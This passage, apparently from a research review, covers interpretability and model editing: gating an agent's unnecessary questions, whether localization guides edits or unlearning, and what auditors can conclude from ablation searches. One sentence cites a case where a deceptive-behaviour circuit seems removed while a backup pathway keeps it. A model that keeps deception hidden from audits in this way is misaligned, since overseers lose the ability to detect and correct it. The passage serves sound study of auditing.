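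In three runs of Qwen2.5-3B, each with 200 new requests, the gate reduced failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. But it also increased the number of ambiguous requests on which the agent acted without asking, from 8, 6 and 5 to 11, 8 and 9 out of about 100 per run. Simply instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run.

The model appears not to use the information that the first probe reads, because pushing the activation towards "clear" along that probe's direction removed at most one of 74 unnecessary questions. The gate still works because its condition only has to identify the requests on which the shift will help. In gemma-2-2b, a direction associated with the general style of asking or acting worked better than the one learned from the unnecessary questions. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the gate makes the intervention selective,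 while the best direction varies between models.

### Whether locating a component helps to edit it

Gates have to run every time someone uses the model, so a permanent change to the weights may seem preferable. An early and influential test found that knowing where a behaviour comes from did not help in making such a change, though one would expect it to.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, such as the country a university is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer instead. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation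 in the edits' success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. In other versions of the task, including erasing a fact, the location results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. If so, the best layer to edit may not be the one where the model normally gets the answer. They tested only short factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but later work suggests the same.

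In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads chosen by probes worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the edit, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as tuning the whole model. Editing a single head was as effective for five of 24 heads picked at random. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located at the edited component.

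Location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove information than when it is to change an answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that this is because an attacker may find another way to extract a fact if an edit blocks only the step that reads it out. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested removal in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on personal details of invented people. The training allowed these details to change only certain weights, so their true location was known. Existing removal methods looked successful from the models' outputs, but they didn't target the right weights well, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method given the right weights removed the details and resisted the attacks.

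These results are consistent if many places can override an answer but only some hold the information behind it. However, Boglioni and colleagues chose where to store the details, whereas researchers who study an ordinary model don't know where they are stored. Finding a write coordinate also doesn't show which weights to change, because it is only a place where an MLP layer's contributions add up.

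Zavattari and colleagues used the same corrections to train two versions of each model, one only in the layers around the place where their intervention had worked (local training) and the other in all layers (general training). In Qwen2.5-3B, local training met every criterion in three runs, while general training made the model ask too few of the questions it should have asked. In three other models, general training did better, and in Phi-4 the result of local training varied between runs. In all five models, the intervention had changed at least 72% of the unnecessary questions into actions, so a location that works well for steering may still be a poor place to train. They wrote down two rules in advance for predicting which approach would do better, and both failed on new models.

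Chen and colleagues suggest a possible reason: training changes which components make up a circuit, so training only the components that matter now may prevent the model from using others it would have come to rely on. A rule can also guide the choice of training examples, but in Habibi and colleagues' experiment the benefit may have come from human review.

### What an auditor may conclude

Suppose a company wants to use a model to add up invoices, and an auditor finds that the model gets sums right when the second operand ends in 0 and often fails otherwise. If this surrogate rule holds on new sums like those on the company's invoices, the auditor can report that the model is unreliable for most of them. This finding requires only the prediction claim, and it may be enough to reject the model. The auditor can't conclude that the model checks the last digit, or that it ignores properties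 missing from the rule.

If the rule is also anchored to a write coordinate, the auditor can report that the model's answers to certain sums depend on that coordinate under a specified ablation. This could show the developer where to investigate, or test a claim that two behaviours rely on separate components. It doesn't show that altering the coordinate would make the model reliable. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone, when a backup pathway has taken over. To say that the model bases its answer on the last digit, the auditor would need evidence for the computation claim, such as successful interchange interventions.

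#### When the search finds nothing

If an auditor looks for a component behind some behaviour and finds none, the behaviour may still have a mechanism that the search missed. In MechaRule's comparison with exhaustive ablation, the group search found only 11 of the 168 coordinates that could correct wrong answers in Qwen2-7B for one splitter rule. On HANS, the search found reliable agonists only when ablation covered the input as well as the output.

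A failed search is stronger evidence that no important coordinate exists if the search was likely to find one that did. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 50% chance that a single important coordinate exists. If the search would find such a coordinate 97% of the time, as MechaRule's did for the strongest agonists, a failure lowers that probability to about 3%. If it would find one only 7% of the time, roughly the rate for the 168 coordinates, the probability falls only to 48%.

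Even an exhaustive search of single components can miss a mechanism that is spread over several. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task in which the model tracks a changing state. Removing any single component eliminated at most 24% of the effect being studied, but removing a route of four connections eliminated 68.7%. In a closely related task, removing one connection eliminated 94%.

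Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the model the researchers examined and with what tools. For MechaRule, a careful negative finding might be that replacing any one shortlisted write coordinate with its average during output changed at most 20% of the tested answers. Even that claim requires exhaustive ablation, because the group search may not have tested every coordinate individually. Barez and colleagues also point out that if a search uses a simpler stand-in for the model, such as a network built from SAE features, the absence of a mechanism in the stand-in doesn't show that the original model lacks it.

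### The scale of the evidence

All of MechaRule's evidence comes from three models with at most about 7 billion parameters, three narrow tasks and one kind of site, the output of MLP layers. Sovrano and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the results extend to larger models, other architectures or tasks whose mechanisms are more spread out.

Zavattari and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, but in a deliberately simple setting, and only five of the 13 model families they considered were suitable. Their study supports gating as a technique but doesn't test anchored rules.

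The search would take more computation on larger models, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. Llama3-70B has 80 layers with 8,192 write coordinates each, or 655,360 in total, about 6.5 times as many as Qwen2-7B. Each run also takes roughly ten times as much computation, so testing every coordinate would take about 65 times as much. The group search depends on single coordinates having large effects, and whether they still do in models this large is a more serious question.

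Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Barez and colleagues note that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers. An ablation could therefore flip an answer by sending the token to different experts. The anchored rule might then describe when the router changes its selection rather than when the model needs the ablated coordinate.
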